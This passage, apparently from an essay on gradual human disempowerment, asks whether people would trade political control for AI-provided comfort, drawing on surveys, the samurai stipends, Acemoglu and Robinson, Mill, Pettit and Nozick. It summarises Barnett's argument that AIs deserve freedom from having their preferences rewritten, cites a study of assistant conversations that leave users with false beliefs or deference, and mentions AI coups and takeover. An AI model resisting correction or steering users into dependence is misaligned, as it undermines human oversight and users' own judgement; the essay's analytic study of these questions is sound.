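Even in Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account, people don't want to give up control completely. They want to know that they could step in, and that officials would take them very seriously if they did. Theiss-Morse calls this latent representation. People may object to losing a vote they rarely use, just as a household that has never claimed on its fire insurance would object if the insurer cancelled the policy.

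The voting formula shows how a rarely used right can be valuable. Suppose a mother has 100 at stake in the local school's decisions in an ordinary year but 5,000 in a bad year, perhaps because the school plans to end the special teaching her son depends on. Acting costs her 15 and has a 2 percent chance of changing the decision.

| | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| What she has at stake (B) | 100 | 5,000 |
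| Expected gain from acting (p·B) | 2 | 100 |
| Cost of acting (C) | 15 | 15 |
| Does she act? | No | Yes, for a net gain of 85 |

If one year in ten is bad, the right to act is worth 8.5 a year to her, although she uses it only about once a decade. If comfort made bad years ten times rarer, the right would be worth only 0.85 a year. So abundance could make people care less about keeping control in reserve, but it wouldn't make them indifferent. If the school ignored every complaint, p would be zero and the right would be worth nothing.

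Having a say that changes nothing may even be worse than having none. In an experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, people who first told a self-interested decision-maker what they wanted were much more upset by the outcome than people who had no chance to speak.

The stealth theory therefore supports only part of the pacification claim. It suggests that people will readily stop using their influence if they trust those in charge, but not that they would agree to lose it. The family in the flat might trust the AI systems that run the neighbourhood. But the parents' votes and complaints change nothing, so they lack the reserve power that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse say people want.

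### Would people let AI govern?

An AI system has no relatives to hire or re-election campaign to fund, so people might see it as the neutral decision-maker that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe. The company that owns it could still act in its own interest, and people seem to distinguish between the two. In international online surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, 15.5 percent of participants distrusted AI chatbots, while 36.9 percent distrusted AI companies, according to the organisation's research director, Zarinah Agnew.

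The best-known result comes from a May 2025 round with 1,052 participants in 68 countries, described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28 percent for elected officials. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* restates this as 58 percent trusting chatbots more than their representatives. That doesn't follow, because some people may trust both. Based on these two figures, the share who trusted chatbots but not officials could be from 30 to 58 percent.

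People can trust a chatbot without wanting it to govern. In a later round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 percent chose an AI deciding for them, while 8.4 percent chose a human deciding for them and 49.7 percent wanted to decide themselves with an AI explaining the issues.

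These participants were not typical of the world's population. They were internet users from a paid survey site, and 67 percent were under 35. People can also say in a survey that they would like to study the issues and decide without having to do it. A third of participants sounded more like Carol and preferred having an AI apply existing rules quickly to sitting through a longer meeting.

The Pew Research Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, and 60% said AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). In an older European survey that offered a choice between AI and politicians, a quarter of respondents preferred AI (reported in World Economic Forum, 2019, *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*).

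The table shows how much the answer depends on the question.

| What people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An AI deciding for them is the way they would most like to handle community decisions | International, later round | 3.7% |
| AI should play a big role in governing the country | Americans, June 2025 | 4% |
| They would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions | Europeans, 2019 | 25% |
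| AI should play at least a small role in governing the country | Americans, June 2025 | 27% |
| AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives | International, later round | 36.6% |
| They trust their chatbot to act in their best interests | International, May 2025 | 58% |

The samples differ, but the 3.7 and 36.6 percent figures come from the same survey, so wording must explain much of the gap between them. People respond more favorably to AI when a question compares it with politicians or asks whether it is competent, and less favorably when they can choose to keep the decision themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58 percent for the question about better decisions, but the Project's other reports give about 37 percent, so the 58 percent is probably the result on trust.

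Good results don't seem to be enough for most participants. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 percent of participants in the later international survey said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45 percent of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, so for them good results would not replace having a say.

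In the June 2025 survey, 61 percent of Americans also said they wanted more control over AI in their own lives, up from 55 percent in 2024, while 17 percent were comfortable with the control they had. Yet 73 percent would let AI help with daily tasks at least a little. These answers are compatible, because people can want help that they are free to refuse. But someone who only wants to turn off an AI feature on a phone could also ask for more control, so the answers are weak evidence of how much say people want over government. Americans have not become less worried about AI either. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

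### Asking Claude what to do

Some people already willingly let AI make decisions for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and David Duvenaud was a co-author.

The researchers looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning those that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In a typical case, a user asks Claude exactly what to write to a partner, sends it and comes back for the next message. A smaller Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is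 a sizeable error on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or actions were even rarer. When the researchers included moderate cases, the rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent in those about software. They could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they may have missed people who consult Claude about a small decision every day.

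In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, but they had no user ratings of less directive answers to the same requests.

Some users later changed their minds. A few sent messages that Claude had drafted and then told it "it wasn't me". Conversations in which people had acted against their own values got much lower ratings than average, though partly because the researchers identified these cases by looking for regret. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings, probably because the users hadn't noticed. So people's approval when they hand over a decision doesn't reliably predict whether they will be glad they did.

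Even if people do like to defer, this is weak evidence about politics. A man who asks Claude how to reply to his girlfriend can ignore the answer, and nobody else has to follow it. If an AI system governed the country, its decisions would bind him and neighbours who objected, and he could not opt out on his own. He may also ask for help because he cares a great deal about the result, as people do when they hire a lawyer.

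Delegating political opinions would be more worrying. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who wants to save a forest but has little time, so they have an AI write a public comment, but the comment misstates their position. If this happened to many people, officials would receive many comments without learning what the public wanted.

### Comfort in exchange for influence

None of these surveys asked people whether they would give up political influence for a comfortable income. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (July 2026) comes closest. It reports that American voters leaned towards the economy when asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or escaping human control. This does not establish that people care more about income than control, because losing a job also means losing control over one's life, and "human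 control" can mean the ability to restrain a machine rather than citizens' say in government. The order might also reverse if incomes were guaranteed, since that would remove much of the economic worry.

A better survey would describe an AI system that runs public services well and guarantees every household twice its present income for life, but that no election can change. It would ask some respondents whether they preferred this to their present income and their vote. It would offer others the same system, except that a majority could switch it off. If many more people accepted the second version, the difference would show how much they valued being able to take back control.

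Like the existing surveys, this one would reach only people who live without AI-provided abundance. Someone behind on the rent has a strong reason to trade influence for twice the income, but a person who already has plenty would gain much less from it. Today's answers could therefore exaggerate how readily comfortable people would give up their influence. They could also understate it, since people who have lived well under such a system for years might trust it more than anyone does now. Respondents today also live in countries where politicians need votes and employers need workers, so few know what it would be like to have no leverage at all.

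## Can comfort outlast the loss of influence?

Even if people settle for comfort and stop demanding influence, whoever runs the system could decide years later to spend less on them. Whether the comfort lasts depends on why the provider was paying for it and whether people could do anything about a cut.

### Why a promise may not be enough

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe let poorer men vote, when those men were likely to vote for higher taxes on the rich. The elites could have kept power and paid the poor to stay calm. But the poor could threaten a revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump, and once the danger passed, the elites would have no reason to keep paying. This is a commitment problem, because the elites couldn't make a believable promise to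 keep paying while they had the power to break it. Once poorer men had the vote, they could set the taxes themselves.

A few numbers show how the model works. Suppose a revolution would be worth 40 to a poor household, and the elite can afford to pay the household at most 10 a year. The household values income a year away at 90 percent of income now. The elite pays only in years when a revolution is possible. If one is possible this year, and has a chance q of being possible in any later year, the elite's promise is worth

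10 + 90q

| What the household is offered | Value | Does it accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, with revolution possible every other year (q = 0.5) | 55 | Yes |
| Payments, with revolution possible one year in ten (q = 0.1) | 19 | No |
| Payments, with revolution never possible again (q = 0) | 10 | No |
| The vote, which brings 10 every year | 100 | Yes |

Poor people who can threaten the elite may often get benefits without the vote, because they can enforce the elite's promises themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe and introduced Bismarck's social insurance long before it became a democracy.

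The third row matters for AI. If people are about to lose their leverage for good, they can count on only the first payment of the lifelong comfort a selfish elite promises them. Ceasing to demand control doesn't create this problem by itself. In the model, the promise holds only if people could revolt when the payments stopped, and contented people who still have their leverage could. Their comfort is fairly safe as long as rulers believe that a cut would stir them to act.

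British history fits the model reasonably well. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need. An economic downturn followed, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. The next year, Parliament passed a reform that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped spread the vote, especially to women. Their evidence makes fear of revolution a likely cause of the main reforms, but it can't show how much each cause contributed.

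### Twenty quiet years

If people's leverage shrinks while they are content, they may have too little left when they need it. Suppose AI replaces more workers every year, which reduces people's leverage by 10 percent a year, and nobody objects because they are comfortable. In year 20 the government cuts everyone's payments. By then people have 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of their original leverage. If reversing the cut takes half of the original leverage, they could have reversed it in year 6, when they had 53 percent left, but not in year 7, when they had 48 percent.

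This assumes that leverage is a single quantity that falls at a steady rate and that nobody rebuilds it. The result depends heavily on the rate. At 3 percent a year, people would have 54 percent of their leverage left in year 20 and could still reverse the cut. Leverage might also last for a long time and then collapse, for instance if a few thousand engineers could still shut down the power grid until machines replaced them too.

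Votes and courts don't wear out this way. If people's leverage rests on them, they could still have all of it in year 20, however little they work. But they can also lose it in a day. If there is a 3 percent chance each year that a government cancels elections or starts ignoring judges, the chance that neither happens in 20 years is 54 percent. Acemoglu and Robinson's model makes the strong assumption that nobody can take the vote back. In a later paper, *Theory of Political Transitions*, they point to many military coups in Latin America that specifically aimed to reduce redistribution.

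People have often defended elections with strikes, or relied on soldiers who refused to fire. If full automation ended both, people might keep the vote for a while out of habit, as in Leicht's "thick veneer" view, but it would be easier to take away. In this example, comfort does harm mainly by delaying protest. Unhappy people might have protested in year 3, when they still had 73 percent of their leverage.

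### The samurai's stipends

Japan's samurai lived on payments after losing the role that had justified those payments. They were a hereditary warrior class that made up 5 or 6 percent of a population of about 30 million, according to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*. Their lords paid most of them a stipend in return for military service. Japan was at peace for most of the two and a half centuries before the 1860s, but the stipends continued because samurai also governed the country.

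In 1868, reformers who were mostly samurai themselves overthrew the shogun, the military ruler, and set up the Meiji government. The next year, a member of its new assembly proposed ending the samurai's hereditary stipends, arguing that they made samurai idle, according to Fuchinoue, a researcher at Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University. When conscription began in January 1873, samurai were no longer the only people who owed military service, so they lost the formal reason for their stipends.

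In December 1873, the government first offered samurai who had small stipends cash and bonds worth six years' income to give them up. Nearly 95,000 accepted this or a later, wider offer. On 5 August 1876, the government made the exchange compulsory for everyone else who held a stipend. Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, reports that about 313,500 people, including the former lords, received bonds worth 174.6 million yen. The table shows the fall in the yearly value of the stipends and of the interest that replaced them.

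| Year | Yearly value (million yen) |
|---|---|
| 1869 | 34.6 |
| 1871 | 22.7 |
| 1879 | 14.5 |

These totals leave out inflation, which made the loss larger. Most recipients were low-ranking samurai, whose bonds averaged 415 yen and paid about 8 sen a day in interest (100 sen made a yen), roughly a third of the 24 sen a labourer earned.

The government was most careful with the samurai it had most reason to fear. Fuchinoue describes special decrees for Kagoshima, the former Satsuma domain, and suggests they may have been meant to calm discontent. Most samurai got bonds paying 7 percent interest, but one group of bonds paid 10 percent, and 92 percent of that group went to Kagoshima.

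Satsuma's samurai rebelled anyway, led by Saigo Takamori, a former member of the government. The fighting lasted from 15 February to 24 September 1877 (National Diet Library, *Satsuma Rebellion*). The rebels had 30 mortars and thousands of modern rifles, according to National Geographic's *Who Was Saigo Takamori, the Last Samurai?* (2017). But the government had ordered gunpowder out of Kagoshima beforehand, and the rebels were short of ammunition and badly outnumbered, according to Kagoshima Prefecture's account of the war. The military history site Weapons and Warfare says the government sent 65,000 soldiers, lost 6,000 of them and spent 42 million yen. That is more than twice what it had paid in stipends in 1876. The samurai could still do this much damage, but they did not get their stipends back.

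The parallel with an AI economy fails in several places. Samurai were a privileged minority living off other people's taxes, and some thought this was wrong. Abei Iwane, a former samurai in Fukushima, wrote an angry letter to his governor in 1874 because officials were stopping him from giving up his stipend. The government was also short of money, and stipends took about a third of its revenue. Many samurai were already poor, and some had rebelled in 1874 and 1876, so comfort hadn't lulled them. The Satsuma rebels said they were acting over an alleged government plot to kill Saigo, although Fuchinoue thinks they were probably unhappy about the stipends too. Japan is therefore useful evidence about what happens to payments when the recipients' leverage falls, but it is little evidence about whether comfort makes people miss their chance to resist.

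### Law, low costs and time to react

People who expect comfort to last can cite pensioners. Most pensioners no longer work, so they can't strike, yet rich democracies have paid them for generations. Cutting pensions would also alarm workers who expect to receive them later. But pensioners also have political power, which older Americans have used to defend Social Security. So people can keep their benefits without leverage from work if they have another source of leverage.

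Legal claims can also depend on the claimant's leverage. When the Meiji government took over the lords' debts, it in effect cancelled about 80 percent of what the lords owed Japanese lenders, by Nakamura's estimate, and big moneylenders in Osaka went bankrupt. Foreign lenders got most of their money back in cash. The government also let the domains repay farmers who had paid their taxes in advance, because it feared the farmers would take up arms. This was just after a civil war, and courts in a stable democracy would probably treat creditors more evenly.

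Low costs are a better reason for optimism. Ending the samurai's stipends freed up a large part of the Japanese budget, but if AI made food, housing and medicine so cheap that a comfortable life for everyone took a thousandth of the economy's output, almost nobody would gain by withdrawing it, and even slightly generous owners would keep paying. Land and energy might stay expensive, though, if data centres and power plants competed for them. A government may also want the power to withdraw benefits even when doing so saves nothing, because the threat keeps people obedient, as Kuwait's revocations of citizenship have done.

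In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) asks why people couldn't deal with a gradual loss of influence as it emerges. Davidson, who has also written about AI-enabled coups, argues that a coup or an AI takeover might be impossible to stop by the time anyone noticed it. A gradual loss would give people years to see what was going wrong. They would understand the problem much better then than they do now, and they could use powerful AI to help fix it. He concludes that work on this problem can wait, while work on coups and takeovers is urgent.

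This is a strong argument if the people who notice the problem still have the power to act. Davidson doubts that well-designed AI would leave everyone powerless, and finds it hard to see how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose control. But he accepts that power could end up with a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials. The family in the flat would not be among them, and those people might not want to fix the problem. If the family's leverage fell by 10 percent a year, it would lose 41 percent of it while waiting five years to learn more.

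People could get some of the benefits of waiting without all the drawbacks by agreeing on a trigger in advance. For example, a law might give citizens new voting rights over AI companies once wages fell below 40 percent of national income. It would have to be passed while most citizens still worked.

### Owning the machines

If machines do all the work, people might stay secure by owning them. Davidson points out that AI systems don't own capital by default, so the profits would go to human owners, and governments could tax anything the systems did earn. But most people own very little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for Americans' ownership of public companies, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person owns everything.

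Owners can also grow richer while losing influence. Suppose a family's investments grow by 5 percent a year while all the wealth in the economy grows by 10 percent, because the fastest growth is in new AI companies that the family can't invest in. After 20 years the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of total wealth has fallen by about 60 percent. Even a large shareholder may know little about what a company's managers are doing, and would probably know even less if the managers were AI systems.

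Europe's landed aristocrats owned much of the capital and held most of the political power when industrialisation began. They lost their dominance over the next century or two. Many of their heirs in Britain are still rich, but Russia's aristocrats also lost their property in the revolution. So capital can keep a family comfortable long after the family has lost its influence, as long as the law protects its property.

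In Japan, the amount of capital people had affected whether their comfort lasted. The 519 people with the largest stipends, mostly former lords, received bonds worth an average of about 60,500 yen, and the richest of them stayed among the country's top earners for decades. They also had friends in government, who helped them set up a bank that paid dividends of 10 to 12 percent. Low-ranking samurai couldn't live on the interest from their bonds, and many sold or mortgaged them. By 1882–83, in the areas Nakamura has figures for, former samurai held only about 18 percent of the bonds originally issued there.

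Growiec and colleagues recommend universal basic capital, which is similar to those bonds but has a rule that would have prevented the sales. Everyone gets a right to a share of the income from capital, and nobody can sell or accumulate these rights. In a 2025 version by Garman, large companies would have to transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. In 2026, Korinek and Lockwood proposed spreading ownership of AI companies widely, partly as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop.

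These shares would rise in value with the economy. A basic income paid from taxes on capital could give people the same amount, but Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to avoid the taxes and lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than their profits. Universal basic capital would leave fewer such owners to lobby. It would still depend on a law that a later government could repeal. The researchers also warn that sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights.

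A constitutional guarantee would be harder to repeal, but it has to cover the payments themselves. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the state's oil fund, but not the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Someone also has to enforce the guarantee. Today a court can make a government resume payments because officials and police usually obey court orders. If AI systems did those jobs, the guarantee would depend on whether they were built to follow a court order over a minister's instructions, and on who could change that.

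## If people are content without control, is anything lost?

Suppose such guarantees hold, so that nobody can cut the payments to the family in the flat. The AI systems run the school and the neighbourhood well, and the parents are satisfied, although they can't change how any of it works. Some writers think these parents have lost nothing that matters, and others think they have lost a great deal without minding. Happiness surveys can't settle this, because both sides can agree that the parents are happy.

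### Aristocrats and grown children

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) that people could lose most of their share of wealth and power without coming to harm. In what he calls peaceful disempowerment, people suffer no violence and keep their property and legal rights. His example is the landed aristocracy during industrialisation. Many aristocrats invested in industry and grew richer, and most of the new wealth did not come at the expense of those who didn't invest.

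Barnett also thinks the AIs who gain power may matter morally. Parents accept that their children will grow up, pursue their own goals and perhaps become more powerful than they are. If an AI has a mind as sophisticated as an adult's, Barnett sees no good reason to deny it the same freedom merely because it isn't biological. He asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite its preferences whenever it wants something else. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks many researchers approach AI much as these parents treat their child. He accepts that there are practical reasons to give AIs freedom slowly, because their behaviour is hard to predict.

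Even if AIs deserve a part in running the world, the comparison with aristocrats doesn't show that people should have none. In democracies, the descendants of aristocrats have the same political rights as everyone else, while the parents in the flat have no effective say. Parents also share power with their grown children rather than handing it all over. Barnett himself describes humans and AIs sharing power, though he thinks the human share could become very small.

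It also matters who gains the power. In a reply to Barnett, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that other groups overtook the aristocrats by earning wages. AIs would probably earn little more than the cost of running them, because people could always make more copies. In that case, the family's influence would pass to the owners of AI companies, so the family would have no reason to accept the loss for the AIs' sake.

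### Letting a better judge decide

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that refusing to hand over decisions to a well-aligned AI might be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI that really pursues their interests could be much better on every count. This argument doesn't depend on the interests of AIs. He even suggests that handing over decisions could increase people's "effective control".

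Suppose parents want a safe crossing outside the school. For ten years they elect councillors who promise one but don't build it. Then an AI system takes over the council's work and builds the crossing within a month. The parents can no longer change the council's decisions, so they have less control in the usual political sense. But they have what they were trying to get, which is what matters to Davidson.

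Parents also disagree with each other, and some would rather spend the money on a playing field. Davidson suggests that each person could have an AI to represent their political interests. If people could instruct and dismiss these representatives, they would keep control and delegate only the work, as a client does with a lawyer. A system that nobody can dismiss is a harder case, because it would have to keep serving people well as their wants changed, even though they could not correct it.

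### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill attacked the idea, common in Victorian Britain, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good monarch. He pointed out that the monarch would have to follow every branch of government in every district, with only 24 hours in a day. An AI system could probably do this. But Mill was willing to assume that the monarch could too, and asked what would become of the subjects if one person of "superhuman mental activity" managed everything for them.

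Mill thought few people think hard about a question when their conclusions can't affect anything. A good despot's subjects would stay competent in their family and business affairs, but they would know public affairs only as people know a trade they have never practiced. They would also care less about their country, because people's sympathies depend on having something to do for others. They would accept bad decisions as things they couldn't change. Mill concluded that in an advanced country, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one because it saps people's energy. He thought the Romans might have rebelled against Tiberius if they had not first lived under the milder rule of Augustus.

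Mill's historical evidence is poor, because it rests largely on a contrast between energetic free peoples and stagnant "Oriental" ones, a common prejudice of his time. People also spend years mastering chess or the violin without expecting to put it to practical use. The family in the flat could run a choir or care for sick neighbours, which would exercise both judgement and sympathy, but they would get much less practice at settling public questions with people they disagree with. That is a loss only if the ability is valuable even when the system can run without it. Mill thought it was, because he regarded improving the people themselves as the main purpose of good government.

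Mill also predicted that any real education eventually makes people claim control over their own actions. His example was the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, whose Jesuit teachers had not meant to produce rebels. If he was right, a good AI tutor would eventually make the children in the flat want some control. Lasting contentment without control would then be a sign that the system was educating people badly.

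### A kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people under a kind ruler lack freedom even if their abilities are intact. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will. The idea comes from ancient Rome, where a slave with a kindly master was still a slave. Pettit compares this definition with those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin.

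Suppose the parents can send their daughter to Oak School or Elm School, and they prefer Oak. The table shows whether their choice is free under each definition as Pettit presents it.

| Situation | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official has closed Oak | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| An official has closed Elm | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Both are open, but an official could close either at will | Free | Free | Unfree |

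For Hobbes, people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. On his view, people are free only if all their options are open, including those they don't want. Pettit adds that no one else may have the power to close those options. If an official could close either of two schools to parents but leaves both open, the parents have a choice only because the official allows it.

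Pettit's test is whether people can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The parents could probably do this with their neighbours, but not with a minister who could change the AI system's instructions whenever he liked. The answer is less clear if no human could change the instructions. Pettit thinks only agents can dominate people, while natural obstacles merely limit what people can do. So in that case the parents would be dominated only if the AI system itself counted as an agent.

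Pettit argues that a slave's position is wrong even if the master never interferes. On that view, the family in this case has reason to mind a power that nobody will ever use against them, even though their comfort is secure. Someone who judges a life only by how well it goes won't accept this, and more facts about the slave's life are unlikely to change either side's mind.

### What the experience machine shows

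The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to show that people care about more than how their lives feel. In a 1974 thought experiment, he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. In a later version, they would stay connected for life and forget that they had chosen it. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this as evidence that they want to live their own lives rather than have a machine do it for them.

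In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested a reversed version of Nozick's thought experiment by asking students to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could leave. He still argues, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), that people may refuse Nozick's offer because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Dan Weijers and Richard Rowland ran further tests, the main ones reported in Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) and Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017).

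| Researcher | The choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Leave your present life for the machine | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Choose for a stranger who has spent half his life in each, where the machine is much more pleasant | 54.5% |
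| Rowland | Choose for a similar stranger, where both lives are equally pleasant | 10% |

The studies were small, with at most 24 students in each of De Brigard's groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 people who chose reality said it made no difference. Together, the results suggest that most people give some weight to reality but will trade it for enough pleasure.

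They may also be thinking of other people. In a later survey, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) found that 42 percent of 140 Americans thought accepting a place in the machine would be best for them. The figure was 68 percent in a separate group of 101, who imagined that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. People may therefore prefer reality largely because they want to be with those they know.

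The family in the flat has real meals, friends and children, so they are not in Nozick's experience machine. A sham election would be more like the machine. If the system let the parents vote on the school's reading list, ignored the votes and happened to choose the books they wanted, they would feel they had influence when they had none. People who refuse the machine because they want to act, and not just feel that they are acting, should object to this election too.

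Status quo bias is more directly relevant. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a study of electricity customers, some with reliable but expensive service and others with cheaper, less reliable service. When offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 percent of each group preferred the one they already had, and only 6 percent wanted the other group's. Similarly, people who have a vote might refuse to give it up, while similar people who have never had one might see no reason to want it. Neither reaction would be good evidence of how valuable a vote is.

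### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. In his account, a person feels the strain of wanting something impossible and stops wanting it without noticing why. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* stresses that for Elster this happens unconsciously. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as a Stoic might, is not forming an adaptive preference in his sense.

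Suppose a woman hoped to join the school board, but AI systems replaced it, and she now says board meetings were always a waste of time. She might be like the fox. Her neighbour, who served on the board for six years and was glad to leave, says the same thing but learned it from experience. Elster would object that the first woman's preference isn't really her own, so satisfying it doesn't justify the arrangement that produced it.

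The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also objected that people who have lived with oppression, such as wives in very unequal households, may lower their expectations and say they are satisfied. Sen and Nussbaum therefore judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, as well as by whether they have what they want. Nussbaum's list of the most important abilities includes taking part effectively in political choices.

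The two accounts differ about people who have never had any influence. These people are unlike the fox, because they did not start out wanting a say and then fail to get it. But on Nussbaum's account they still lack something important, however satisfied they are.

### When does contentment count as consent?

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about a contented population:

- Did people know about the alternatives?
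- Could they have refused without suffering for it?
- Can they reverse the choice?

The first guards against wants that people have only because they know nothing else. The second reflects Pettit's point that an offer people can't refuse reduces their freedom just as a penalty does, even if they welcome it. The third means that people don't have to depend on one decision made long ago.

Imagine two equally comfortable countries, Arlen and Velm. Thirty years ago, after two years of debate, the adults of Arlen voted 70 to 30 percent to let AI systems govern. Their incomes would have been the same whichever way they voted. If a tenth of adults sign a petition, human officials must hold another vote, and a simple majority brings back elected government. In Velm, elections ended a century ago. Schools don't mention them, and there is no procedure for restoring them.

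| | Arlen | Velm |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives known? | Yes | No |
| Refusal possible? | Yes | No, nobody asked them |
| Reversible? | Yes | No |

Contentment in Arlen counts as consent, with some reservations. Nearly a third of voters opposed the change, and people under 48 were too young to vote on it. Their consent depends on the right of recall. If Mill is right about what happens to unused abilities, nobody would know how to govern after a few decades, and this right could become useless. Arlen could reduce that risk by having citizens run some towns themselves.

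The contentment of people in Velm doesn't count as consent, but that doesn't prove they are badly off or would choose differently. Nobody alive today agreed to the United States constitution either, but Americans can learn about other systems and campaign to amend it. The third question therefore matters most for people born into a system. Qatar's referendum would do badly on the second question because the vote was not free.

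One way to learn more would be to give half of Velm's towns elected councils for ten years and then ask everyone what they prefer. If each half wanted to keep what it had, habit would be a likely explanation. If the towns with councils chose to give them up, that would be much better evidence that the people of Velm had been content without them.

### Who decides what people really want?

Critics think tests like this are paternalistic. A woman in Velm could reasonably resent a philosopher who told her that her satisfaction didn't count. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, makes the charge in the title of *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*. Liberals have traditionally treated people's choices as a reasonable guide to what they value, but Sen does not always trust those choices. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that stricter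 conditions on which desires count can encourage governments to override what people want.

But the test only rules out her rulers citing her satisfaction as proof that she agreed to their rule. It doesn't require anyone to force her to vote. The objection also applies to the rulers, since a system that decides what is good for people and gives them no way to refuse is itself paternalistic.

Even so, offering people a choice changes their situation. Sen's remedy for adapted wants is democratic discussion, but if the people of Velm have to debate whether they want a say, they already have one. Some of them may dislike the arguments that follow and wish they had never been asked.

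The disagreement is sharpest if everyone in Velm tries elections for ten years and then votes by nine to one to give them up permanently, with no right of recall. They would know the alternative and could have kept it. A critic of paternalism could say that outsiders must respect the result, and Davidson might add that it is a good one if the AI systems govern better. Pettit would say that the people of Velm had chosen a master. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom doesn't include the right to sell oneself into slavery. The vote would also bind people not yet born, who would have no more choice than Velm's people had before the trial.
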